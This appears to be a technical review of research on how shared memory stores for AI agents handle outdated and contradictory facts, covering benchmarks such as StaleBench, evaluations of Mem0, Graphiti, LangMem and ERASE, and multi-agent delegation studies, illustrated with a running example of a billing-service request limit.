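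Abstaining lowers accuracy when the store has a reliable rule for choosing a value. *StateFuse* (2026) describes a shared memory for several agents that keeps conflicting values visible. On 282 questions from the same collection as FactConsolidation, this memory scored 97.5 percent when it chose a value, the same as a store that kept only the latest entry. A cautious policy of abstaining on conflicts lowered accuracy to 64.9 percent and prevented almost no errors, since 2.1 percent of the cases still ended in a confident wrong answer.

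An agent asked for the billing limit after the move to the enterprise plan can report that the notes list a limit of 100 but were written before the move. It can then look up the current limit instead of guessing or refusing to answer.

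## A test on real changing facts and on installed memory software

Invented conversations let researchers control what changes, but they don't show how memory software handles facts that really did change. *StaleBench*, the test by Murshed, examines this with 892 such facts, such as an athlete's team, a company's owner or a country's head of government. They come from TempLAMA, a collection based on the public database Wikidata that lists the years in which each fact was true. From 2010 to 2020, each fact had only one value in any given year and changed at least once. The average fact had 2.1 values.

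A program turned each value into a short sentence, such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe", and sent the sentences to a memory store in date order, with the year in a separate field. The questions name the subject but not the value, as in "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" The right answer is Wikidata's value for the final year. Murshed tuned the search methods on 424 of the facts and tested them on the other 468.

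Because the answers come from Wikidata, no system under test can influence which ones count as right. But the design also makes the newest entry always right, unless Murshed deliberately scrambled the data. No entry retracts an earlier one as wrong. Each value normally gets one sentence, however many years it lasted, so the store contains nothing like Agent B's copies.

### What the search returned

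The test uses two main measures. *Current@1* is the share of questions for which the top-ranked entry gives the current value of the right fact. *Contamination@5* is the share for which the top five entries include both the current value and a stale one. A low contamination score isn't always good, because five entries with only stale values also count as clean. The score needs to be read alongside the share of questions for which the top five include the current value.

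Plain similarity search ranked a stale entry first for 53.0 percent of questions and the current entry first for 46.4 percent. Random choice would do about as well, since there were 2.1 values to choose from on average and a random pick would be right about 48 percent of the time. Keyword search ranked a stale entry first for 59.2 percent of questions.

A simple fix is to take the two most similar entries and put the one with the later date first. This raised current@1 to 92.5 percent. For the 45 facts with three or more values, the score was only 53.3 percent, because the current value was often not among those two entries. Sorting also removes nothing from the results, so the top five were still contaminated for 97.4 percent of questions.

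### Two methods with the same top entry

The central experiment compares two search methods. Both match the name in the question against a list of subjects, find the entries about that subject and put the newest first. The only difference is that one method keeps every entry, while the other replaces the old entry when a new one about the same subject arrives. They return the same top entry for all 468 questions, and that entry is current 98.9 percent of the time. The other four entries returned include outdated values under the first method and only statements about other facts under the second.

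Two language models then answered the questions using the top five entries: Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model that ran on a local machine, and GLM-4.6, a larger one. An answer counted as right if it named the current value and no stale one. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Top entry current | Top five contaminated | Qwen right | GLM right | Qwen right, years shown | GLM right, years shown |
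|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Similarity search, then sort by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Match by name, keep every entry | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Match by name, keep only the latest | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Without years in the context, Qwen scored 98.3 percent with a clean context and 32.7 percent with a contaminated one. GLM scored 97.9 and 68.4 percent. A developer who judged the two methods by their top result would rate them equal. A developer who checked only whether the current value was in the top five results would prefer the method that produces the contaminated context, because it never discards anything.

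The readers could answer few of the questions from training alone. With no context, Qwen got 8.8 percent right and GLM 24.4 percent. These figures count only right answers, so they don't show how often a model's prior matched one of the stale values.

The low scores on contaminated contexts don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning. A reader given two undated sentences that assign Sagan to different teams can't tell which is current. GLM sometimes named both teams. With the contaminated context, its share of stale answers rose by 19.2 percentage points and its share of answers with both values rose by 11.1 points. Both count as errors, although naming both values is a sensible response to an unexplained contradiction. Qwen almost always gave one value. Its share of stale answers rose by 64.5 points, and its share of answers with both values rose by only 1.9.

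### Why sorting by date hurt one reader

Putting the later entry first doubled current@1 compared with plain similarity search, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8 to 32.9 percent, while GLM's rose from 61.1 to 67.7 percent. To find out why, Murshed handwrote contexts that contained only the relevant statements, in a fixed order.

| Statements in the context | Qwen | GLM | Qwen, years shown | GLM, years shown |
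|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Stale value, then current value | 85.0% | 63.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Current value, then stale value | 31.4% | 59.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Stale value only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Qwen tended to give whichever value came last. The prompts listed entries from best match to worst, followed by the question, so sorting the newest entry to the top put it farthest from the question. The last entry about the subject was then often a stale one. GLM showed no clear preference for either position, since the 4.5-point difference between its two orders could be chance. It still lost at least 35 points when a single stale statement was added to the current one. GLM's loss therefore came from the contradiction itself, while the order of the entries added a great deal to Qwen's.

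Reversing the order of the same five entries raised Qwen's accuracy on the date-sorted results from 32.9 to 70.3 percent. Sorting by date had been 22.9 points worse than plain similarity search and was now 13.9 points better. With plain similarity search, the reversal changed 213 of Qwen's 468 answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely moved. When the store kept only one entry per fact, no answers changed. The reversal was tested only on Qwen, and the small effect of order on GLM suggests that GLM would have gained less from it.

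### Showing the year

Most of the gap closed when the prompt showed each entry's year. Qwen then scored 98.3 percent with either name-matching method, and GLM scored 95.7 percent with the contaminated context and 97.2 percent with the clean one. Both models scored more than 92 percent on the hand-written contexts, even in the worst order.

This result adds to that of Ahmed and colleagues, who found that dates did little when the context held only an outdated document. In *StaleBench* the context also holds the newer value, and the reader only has to compare two years. The scores are far higher than Qwen2.5-7B's in the equal-size swap. The reader here was larger, the values were real, and years are a more familiar sign of age than arbitrary numbers. The two experiments don't show which of these differences explains the higher scores.

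For the billing store, the result suggests first trying the simple step of printing "3 March" and "20 March" beside the notes. It doesn't show that one later date would outweigh three notes with the same wrong figure. The closest test used 42 facts, each with two stale values and the current value placed between them. Showing the years raised Qwen's accuracy from 26.2 to 95.2 percent and GLM's from 40.5 to 97.6 percent. But the two stale values differed from each other, so neither had a majority.

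### When the dates or the order of arrival are wrong

When Murshed scrambled the two signals of age separately, the dates and the order of arrival, current@1 changed as follows.

| Method | Normal | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, then sort by date | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Latest arrival replaces the old entry | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| New entry replaces the old one only if its date is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

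When a method failed, it performed about as well as plain similarity search. When both signals were wrong, no method recovered, because nothing in the store showed which value was current.

A more realistic fault is an old report that arrives late. For a share of the facts, Murshed sent the previous value to the store after the current one, keeping the original dates. When this happened to 10 percent of the facts, replacement by latest arrival put the current value first for 87.5 percent of questions. That fell to 72.9 percent when 25 percent of the facts were affected, and to 48.6 percent when half were. Contamination stayed at zero because the stale value had replaced the current one, leaving no contradictory entry. In the tests with hand-written contexts, a reader given only the stale value answered wrongly every time. Replacing an entry only when the new one had a later date avoided the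 problem completely.

The note that Agent B wrote offline is a late report of this kind, so comparing dates would keep it from replacing Agent C's 600. A summary copied later from Agent B's old notes would be the latest by both signals, so neither replacement rule would stop it.

These tests scored the search results without passing them to the readers. Murshed expects a prompt with dates to depend on correct dates, just as sorting does, but nobody has measured how a reader responds to a wrong year.

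### Recognising two entries as the same fact

Replacement also requires software to recognise that two entries describe the same fact. This was easy when every sentence used the subject's full name. Murshed made it harder by shortening names after the first mention, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard.

Exact name matching then fell from 97.2 to 16.9 percent on current@1. Memory software commonly treats two entries as the same fact when their similarity passes a threshold, and this method fell from 85.9 to 51.3 percent. A matcher that compared names by groups of three letters did better, at 71.4 percent. Applying it to the question as well raised the score to 83.1 percent, and adding a full table of short forms raised it to 91.2 percent. Real nicknames caused further problems, because comparing letters cannot connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

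The language model GLM-4.6 was given each new sentence with the four most similar stored ones and had to identify which, if any, concerned the same fact. It scored 84.6 percent with full names and 45.9 percent with short forms. Its most common error was treating matching entries as separate. Unlike the letter-based matcher, the model had no list of names to work from, so the test shows how well a common setup works rather than which approach is better in principle.

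Project notes are likely to vary even more in wording. If Agent C had written "the payments API now takes 600 calls a minute", software would have to match that note to the billing service's request limit before it could replace the old limit.

Keeping one entry per fact also loses valid values when several are true at once. In a larger set of 2,904 facts, most of which had more than one valid value, perfect replacement put 89.0 percent of the valid values in the top five. A store that kept everything and gave newer entries a ranking bonus reached 94.0 percent.

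### Four memory systems on the same facts

Murshed then ran three installed memory systems and a rebuilt version of a fourth. This evidence is much narrower, covering 150 facts and 329 sentences with one reader, Qwen2.5-14B, which was given no dates. The systems used Qwen2.5-14B or GLM-4.6 to select what to store. "Top entry current" is judged here by the text of the memory, because the systems rewrite what they store.

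| System, version and model that manages the store | Top entry current | Top five contaminated | Reader right | Reader right, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118, Qwen | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11, Qwen | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti 0.29.2 as installed, Qwen | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti 0.29.2, valid facts ranked first, Qwen | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
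| LangMem 0.0.30, Qwen | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem 0.0.30, GLM | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE (rebuilt), Qwen | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE (rebuilt), GLM | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Perfect replacement | 98.7% | 0.7% | 100% | 95.3% |

Mem0 handles stale entries differently depending on the version. When a sentence arrives, version 0.1.118 shows a language model the most similar memories, and the model can add, update or delete a memory, or do nothing. Version 2.0.11 only adds memories. Given two successive teams for Sagan, the older version kept one memory, with the current team, while the newer version kept both and ranked the stale one first. Over the whole sample, version 2.0.11 turned 329 sentences into 857 memories and removed none.

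Mem0 deliberately switched to its add-only method, which it dates to April 2026. Its migration guide, *Open Source*, says the software stores a new fact beside the old one and relies on search to rank current information first. According to Mem0, keeping both facts lets the system distinguish where a user used to live from where they live now. In Murshed's test, however, the open-source search put the current value first less than half the time.

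Murshed did not test Mem0's hosted service, which may do better. Its search can rank memories higher when their dates match the question, a feature that Mem0's *Temporal Reasoning* lists as unavailable in the open-source package. Murshed also did not test later versions of the package, which has now reached version 2.2.1, according to Mem0's release notes. The notes list a search option called *latest_only*, added in version 2.0.16, for programs that connect to the hosted service.

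The older version had a less visible fault. When Qwen managed the memories, an update often changed a memory's label but not its text. For 84 of the 150 questions, the results included a memory that was marked as updated but still gave the stale value. This version put the current value first 91.3 percent of the time according to the labels, but 57.3 percent according to the text. The reader, which saw only the text, scored 72.0 and 62.7 percent with the two versions, and with short names the newer version scored higher.

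GLM rewrote the text properly only after Mem0's prompt was changed. The standard prompt is for extracting facts about the user. GLM applied it literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 sentences, which are about public figures. With a prompt that allowed facts about anyone, the reader scored 80.7 percent when GLM managed the store and 67.3 percent when Qwen did. Mem0's low scores are therefore partly due to testing software made for personal conversations on facts about public figures.

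Murshed also added a small program between Mem0 and the reader. It picked out the memories about the subject of the question and passed on only the newest. Accuracy rose to 90.0 percent for the older version of Mem0 and 99.3 percent for the newer one, which still held the current value for nearly every fact. Since the newest value is always right in this test, the near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. Passing on only the oldest memory is a better test of whether Mem0 removes stale values, because the answer is right only if the stale value is already gone. The older version then scored 35.3 percent. The newer one scored 0.7 percent, the same as a store that removes nothing.

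Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, stores each fact as a link between two entities. According to its documentation, when a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti keeps the old link and records when it stopped being valid. This part worked well. The sample contained 179 replacements, and Graphiti marked 157 facts as no longer valid.

The default search doesn't use those marks. It ranked an invalid fact above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions, and the reader scored 59.3 percent, about the same as with plain similarity search. When Murshed moved the valid facts to the top of the same results, the reader scored 89.3 percent. Using GLM to manage the store hardly changed the search results.

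Graphiti's search options let a developer filter by these dates, but the developer has to know to use them. Zep's *Searching the Graph* explains the default search without mentioning validity, and its sample code prints the text of each fact without dates. A developer who copied that code would not give the reader the dates, the information that closed the gap in the earlier experiment.

In LangMem, made by the software company LangChain, a language model reads each new sentence alongside similar memories and can insert new memories or rewrite old ones. Murshed left deletion off. According to LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, deletion is off by default in one of the two functions that set up the software and on by default in the other, so installations may differ. Qwen made 375 updates and 327 insertions. Because it rewrote old memories to give the current value, only 17.3 percent of the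 results were contaminated, and the reader scored 83.3 percent.

With the same software, GLM wrote its memories as short biographies. One listed a racer's teams from Honda in 2000 to Petronas Yamaha in 2021. The test sentences stopped at 2020, but about a quarter of the top memories named a later year, so GLM had added facts from its own training. One was a team that Sagan joined in 2022. The reader's score fell to 61.3 percent. Most of its errors were values that the test counted as neither current nor stale, and some may have been true at a later date. Still, errors are harder to trace when a store mixes recorded facts with what the model learned in training. If GLM had managed the billing notes and had a wrong idea of the limit, it could have added that idea to the store even though no agent had reported it.

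ERASE, described in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), edits the entries already in the store whenever new text arrives. A model sorts related facts into those that the new text supports, leaves unchanged or contradicts. It rewrites a contradicted fact if it can infer what is now true, and otherwise marks it as false. Each fact carries a dated history of when it was true or false, which the model that answers questions also sees. On questions about news articles and simulated conversations, ERASE scored 6 to 13 percentage points higher than ordinary retrieval. It brought no clear gain when the model had to infer a change from several facts.

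Murshed's version was simpler. One model call decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five nearest entries, and the reader received no history. With GLM, the reader scored 98.0 percent, the best result of the four systems as run. With Qwen, it scored 86.7 percent, partly because Qwen deleted facts unrelated to the new sentence. For 13.3 percent of the facts, no version remained in the results, compared with 1.3 percent under GLM. Short names lowered GLM's score to 81.3 percent because the search often failed to find the old entry to edit.

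Editing neighbouring entries could suit the billing store because it could also update or remove Agent B's copies. When Agent C's note arrived, all three older notes would probably be among its nearest neighbours, and a model could correct or delete each of them. The model would have to recognise that the import job in Note 2 depends on the wrong limit. It would also have to leave the support details in Note 3 unchanged. *StaleBench* never required this kind of partial edit, because each of its sentences contained only one fact.

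## Studies of several agents and of stores that keep errors

The three agents in the billing example work separately and share findings only through notes. A later reader can compare 100 with 600 only if the agents wrote both figures down and the store kept them.

### Where delegation loses a contradiction

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well groups of agents notice contradictions in 11 document-review tasks. In each task, agents read the files behind a business deal and wrote a report on its risks. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some folders but not others, so two documents might give different revenue for the same company and year. The agents received only the ordinary instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the reports, passing those that flagged the discrepancy and treated the numbers accurately.

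Without delegation, one agent read the files and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read files itself, assign them to workers, or do both. With forced delegation, each worker read its own share of the files and the lead had to rely on the workers' findings. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did every task twice under each of these three rules on about the same budget, which gave 438 chances per rule to detect a conflict.

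| Share of conflicts | No delegation | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both figures | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Under forced delegation, the agents together read both figures more often but detected fewer conflicts. The largest loss came when the workers reported to the lead. They had read both figures in 301 cases, but their reports contained both in only 106 of these. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to suspect it and may leave it out of its summary.

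Delegation is only part of the problem. A single agent flagged the conflict in only 71 of the 220 cases where it had both figures in its own context. Östling and Kurfalı also found that models seldom mention a contradiction that nobody asked about.

The fall in detection from 16.2 to 13.2 percent amounts to 13 cases, spread over only 11 tasks, so it could be due to chance. Both GPT models detected fewer conflicts under forced delegation, but Haiku detected slightly more. The loss between workers and lead is better established because it was large for all three models.

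Zhang and colleagues then divided the 301 cases by who had read the two figures and checked how a single agent had done on the same conflicts.

| What happened under forced delegation | Cases | Detected with forced delegation | Detected by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both figures | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read one figure each | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

This comparison favours delegation, because it includes only cases in which the workers had found both figures, whether or not the single agent had. Delegation still did worse when the figures were split between workers. Even when both figures reached the lead, it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts if they came from different workers, compared with 52 of 72 if one worker had supplied both. A worker that has seen both figures can point out the conflict, which may explain much of this difference.

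Optional delegation had the best results, but for different reasons in different models. Haiku used workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8 to 30.1 percent. The GPT models used them in fewer than half their runs, and their workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases per model, so those reports can't explain the GPT models' smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting workers' files overlap and giving the lead access to the documents. But forced delegation changed several things at once, so the study doesn't show which of them made the results worse.

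The study did not use a lasting store, but one that receives only workers' summaries would presumably lose figures in the same way. If Agent C had summarised its 20 March test as "billing service works as expected", no later reader could have discovered the conflict.

### How long a stored error lasts

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes the *propagation* of an error, in which a stored error affects what an agent does, from its *reproduction*, in which the agent's work leads to a new entry that repeats the error. Agent B's notes are a simple case of reproduction. The paper proposes keeping records of what agents did but discarding, after each use, the general lessons drawn from them, so that a wrong lesson can't shape the next one.

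In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how long planted errors survive in an assistant's notes. The assistant stores notes on conversations that contain text and images, and sometimes merges a new note into an older one. They chose questions that the assistant answered correctly, replaced the relevant fact in its notes with a plausible wrong value, and let the conversation run to its end. In a control run, they reordered the sentences of the same notes without changing any facts.

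At the end, 80 percent of the 133 wrong values were still in the store. The assistant then got 45 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 2 percent in the control run. It quoted an altered note as evidence in 97 percent of the wrong answers.

The altered notes seemed to do less harm when the right value was also available elsewhere in the store. They raised the rate of wrong answers by 10 percentage points in those cases and by 68 in the others. This difference follows partly from how Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases, so it doesn't clearly show that a stored correction limits the harm. They counted the right value as available only if the assistant still answered correctly with the altered notes among those it retrieved. If a correct note was present but the assistant followed the wrong one, they put the case in the other group.

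They also asked the model that had built the store to find its own errors. In two thirds of the cases with a wrong value, it found no error at first. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong and allowed up to five attempts, it recovered the right answer in 67 percent of cases. It repaired badly written notes by going back to the original conversation. If every note and every earlier version contains the same wrong value, checking the store can't reveal the error, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding it probably takes outside information. The billing store was in this position until Agent C tested the service.

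An error can also return after a correction. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that used a small language model in a simulated house. At every step, the model rewrote a single running summary from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. At one point, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, but the observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the error about the pot. Later the summary was wrong about the room again, although the agent had not moved. The claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared, without any statement that the pot was empty.

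Choi and colleagues picked out this episode afterwards, so it shows that such a relapse can happen but not how often. A running summary is also more fragile than a store of separate notes, where Note 4 would remain intact whatever later summaries contained. The pot claim disappeared, and the figure of 100 could too. If nothing replaced it, an agent that misread the page again would find nothing in the summary to contradict the misreading.

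*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) compared two ways an error can carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next, through the stored memory and through the questions that follow an earlier wrong answer. The stored memory usually contributed more, and repairing it helped more than repairing the questions. Repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining effect. *Always-On Agents* cites a study by Liu and colleagues of stores that several agents share. Records of past work preserved an evaluator's bias and passed it to later agents. Liu and colleagues found no level of contamination low enough to be safe, even when the records were consolidated perfectly.

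### Settling a conflict once or at every reading

If a store keeps every note, each reader has to resolve any contradictions again. The alternative is to resolve them when a new note arrives and show later readers only the result. Qin and Lu compared the two approaches in a simulated household. Each note described one move of an object and gave its old and new locations. The question was always where one particular object was now, and the store also contained notes about four other objects.

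In the first approach, software updated a single current location as each note arrived. In the second, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, read ten retrieved notes in order of similarity to the question. The table also shows the results when the researchers numbered the notes by arrival, and when they gave the model only the notes about the right object, in order. Each row covers 140 cases.

| Moves of the object | Settled on arrival | Notes by similarity | Numbered notes | Only the right notes, in order |
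|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

The old locations alone did little harm, since the model still got 94.3 percent right after eight moves when it had only the right notes, in order. It struggled to work out the order from a mixed list. Larger models would probably do better, since GPT-5 easily found the last value in Guo and colleagues' ordered lists. Settling early also brought no benefit after a single move, and the billing limit was corrected only once.

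The test suits early settling because every note names its object clearly and arrives in the right order. The result was the opposite on 78 questions about changed facts in ordinary chat histories, where the reader got 52.6 percent right from the settled values and 69.2 percent from the original messages. The small model that maintained the store missed changes that users mentioned in passing, such as a figure that rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in a remark about looking forward to owning a home.

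A larger model detected that change and raised the score to 61.5 percent, but it often stored versions of the same fact under different names. It used 18,050 names for 20,141 stored facts, so old values often remained current under names that no later message had updated.

A compromise worked better against stale answers. The software kept the original messages, but when two retrieved messages gave different values for the same fact, it dropped the older one before the model answered. On questions where a stale answer was possible, this cut the rate of stale answers from 24.1 to 9.3 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 69.2 to 65.4 percent, partly because the software also dropped some messages that the model needed.

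### Mistaken updates and open conflicts

Settling a conflict early risks settling it wrongly. Qin and Lu tested this with an object's true location, a false report that the object had moved, and a later message withdrawing that report. The withdrawal did not repeat the original location, so the right answer was available only if the store still held that location.

After a false report was accepted and then withdrawn, a store that kept replaced values restored the right location every time, and one that deleted them never did. A reader with the original notes found the right location in 97.9 percent of cases when the withdrawal came immediately, and in 92.0 percent when 32 unrelated events came between the report and its withdrawal. Graphiti kept the original location in every case but never restored it, because it had no operation for making an invalidated fact current again. To recover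 from a false report, a store therefore has to keep the old value and be able to reinstate it.

In the billing store, the error came first, so if Agent C had written only that 100 was wrong, there would have been no earlier value to restore. Qin and Lu's system would then leave the limit blank, which is better than a wrong figure, although Agent B's copies might remain under other names.

In another test, two reports gave different locations with no reason to prefer either, until a later check showed which was right. A system that recorded the conflict reported it in every case before the check and gave the right location in 97.9 percent of cases afterwards. A reader with the original notes noticed the conflict in 96.4 percent of cases, but gave the right location in only 57.1 percent after the check. Noticing a contradiction and recognising the note that resolves it are apparently different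 skills, at least for this small model.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared memory in which a language model compares conflicting claims and marks which one to trust before another model answers. Three agents each read one of three disagreeing sources, labelled only A, B and C. The model compared the claims using evidence in the text, such as citations and signs of how recent a source was. On 75 questions, all run with Qwen3-Max, this method got 97 percent right, compared with 63 percent for a single agent that read all three sources and 61 percent for a majority vote among the three agents. In a separate run on 50 questions, removing the comparison lowered the score from 96 to 82 percent.

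This large gain shows that comparing claims in a separate step can work better than choosing while answering, as Reddy and Challaram also found. It doesn't show whether settling a conflict once helps later readers, because none reused the result. The sources also came in the same order every time, so a preference for one position may have contributed to the gain. In a test that replayed changes from a real software project, a version of LatticeMind for tracking such changes scored 51 percent, while a single summary by a language model scored 61 percent. LatticeMind scored lower mainly because it failed to extract some facts from short descriptions.

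### Corrections that never enter the store

A store can settle a conflict between two notes only if it accepts both. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) examines this in MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. Three of the five researchers work for the company that makes MemClaw, so the study is largely the company's test of its own product. It doesn't compare MemClaw with other systems.

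They sent the service 200 pairs of contradictory notes, for example about the region where a piece of software runs. In the 90 cases where the service accepted both notes, the newer value always replaced the older one within about six seconds. But the service rejected 206 of the 400 notes. Before checking for contradictions, it compared each note with existing ones to filter out near-duplicates, and such a filter treats two notes that differ in only one value as almost identical.

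Some rejections came from repetitive wording in the test, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate these from the rest. The filter rejected first and second notes about equally often. When it rejects the second note of a pair, later readers get the old value and no sign of a conflict. The researchers suggest checking for contradictions before the filter runs, or making the filter less strict for notes that state a fact in a structured form.

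The service reliably recorded where notes came from. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four notes, labelling each note with the one it was derived from, and could trace every chain back to its start. Such labels would show a reader that Notes 2 and 3 come from Note 1, if Agent B recorded this when it wrote them.

### The billing limit, step by step

On 25 March, someone asks, "What is the billing service request limit now?" No study has tested this combination of one error, two reworded copies and a later correction. The biases below come from separate experiments, so their effect on these four notes is an inference.

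When notes are written to the store, a duplicate filter favours 100. It might reject Note 4, which differs from Note 1 by a single number, while Agent B's copies might pass because they are worded differently. If the store accepts Note 4 and recognises that it concerns the same fact as Note 1, replacement favours 600. The store may not recognise this, however. Qin and Lu's matching program merged 37 of 133 candidate pairs when given only the names of the facts, but 2 of 135 when also given their values. Even a successful replacement could leave 100 in Agent B's two notes.

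A store that weighs evidence would favour 600 if it had a record of how Agent C found the figure. The software version of LatticeMind, for example, gives an observation of a running system a weight of 40 and a person's note a weight of 12. But Note 4 contains no mention of a test, so Agent C would have to record the test separately.

Retrieval favours 100 if all four notes are still in the store, because keyword search ranks Agent B's copies first and similarity search scores Notes 1 and 4 almost equally. If the retriever returns only three notes and omits the correction, the reader will almost certainly answer 100. Returning all four avoids this, but the reader's context is then contaminated by three stale notes. None of these studies measured how often reworded copies keep a correction from being retrieved.

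The layout of the prompt can favour either value. If the notes are listed with the best match first, Agent B's copies come at the top and either Note 1 or Note 4 comes last, so a reader that tends to give the last value could give either value. Listing the notes from oldest to newest would help that reader but could hurt one that tends to give the first. Printing the dates favours 600 more reliably, judging by *StaleBench*, although its contexts did not contain several copies of the same error.

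When the model reads the notes, repetition bias favours 100, even though Agent B worded the copies differently. The date favours 600, and the model's prior should favour neither figure. Most models would probably answer 100 if the notes had no dates. With dates, a strong model would probably answer 600, but a small model's answer is hard to predict.

The agent can then save its answer as a new note. If it answers 100 and records "billing limit confirmed: 100" on 25 March, the store has four notes with the wrong figure, including the newest. Printing the notes' dates would then favour 100 as well. If the agent answers 600 and records that with a link to Note 4, the new note gives later readers a second mention of the right figure but no independent evidence for it.
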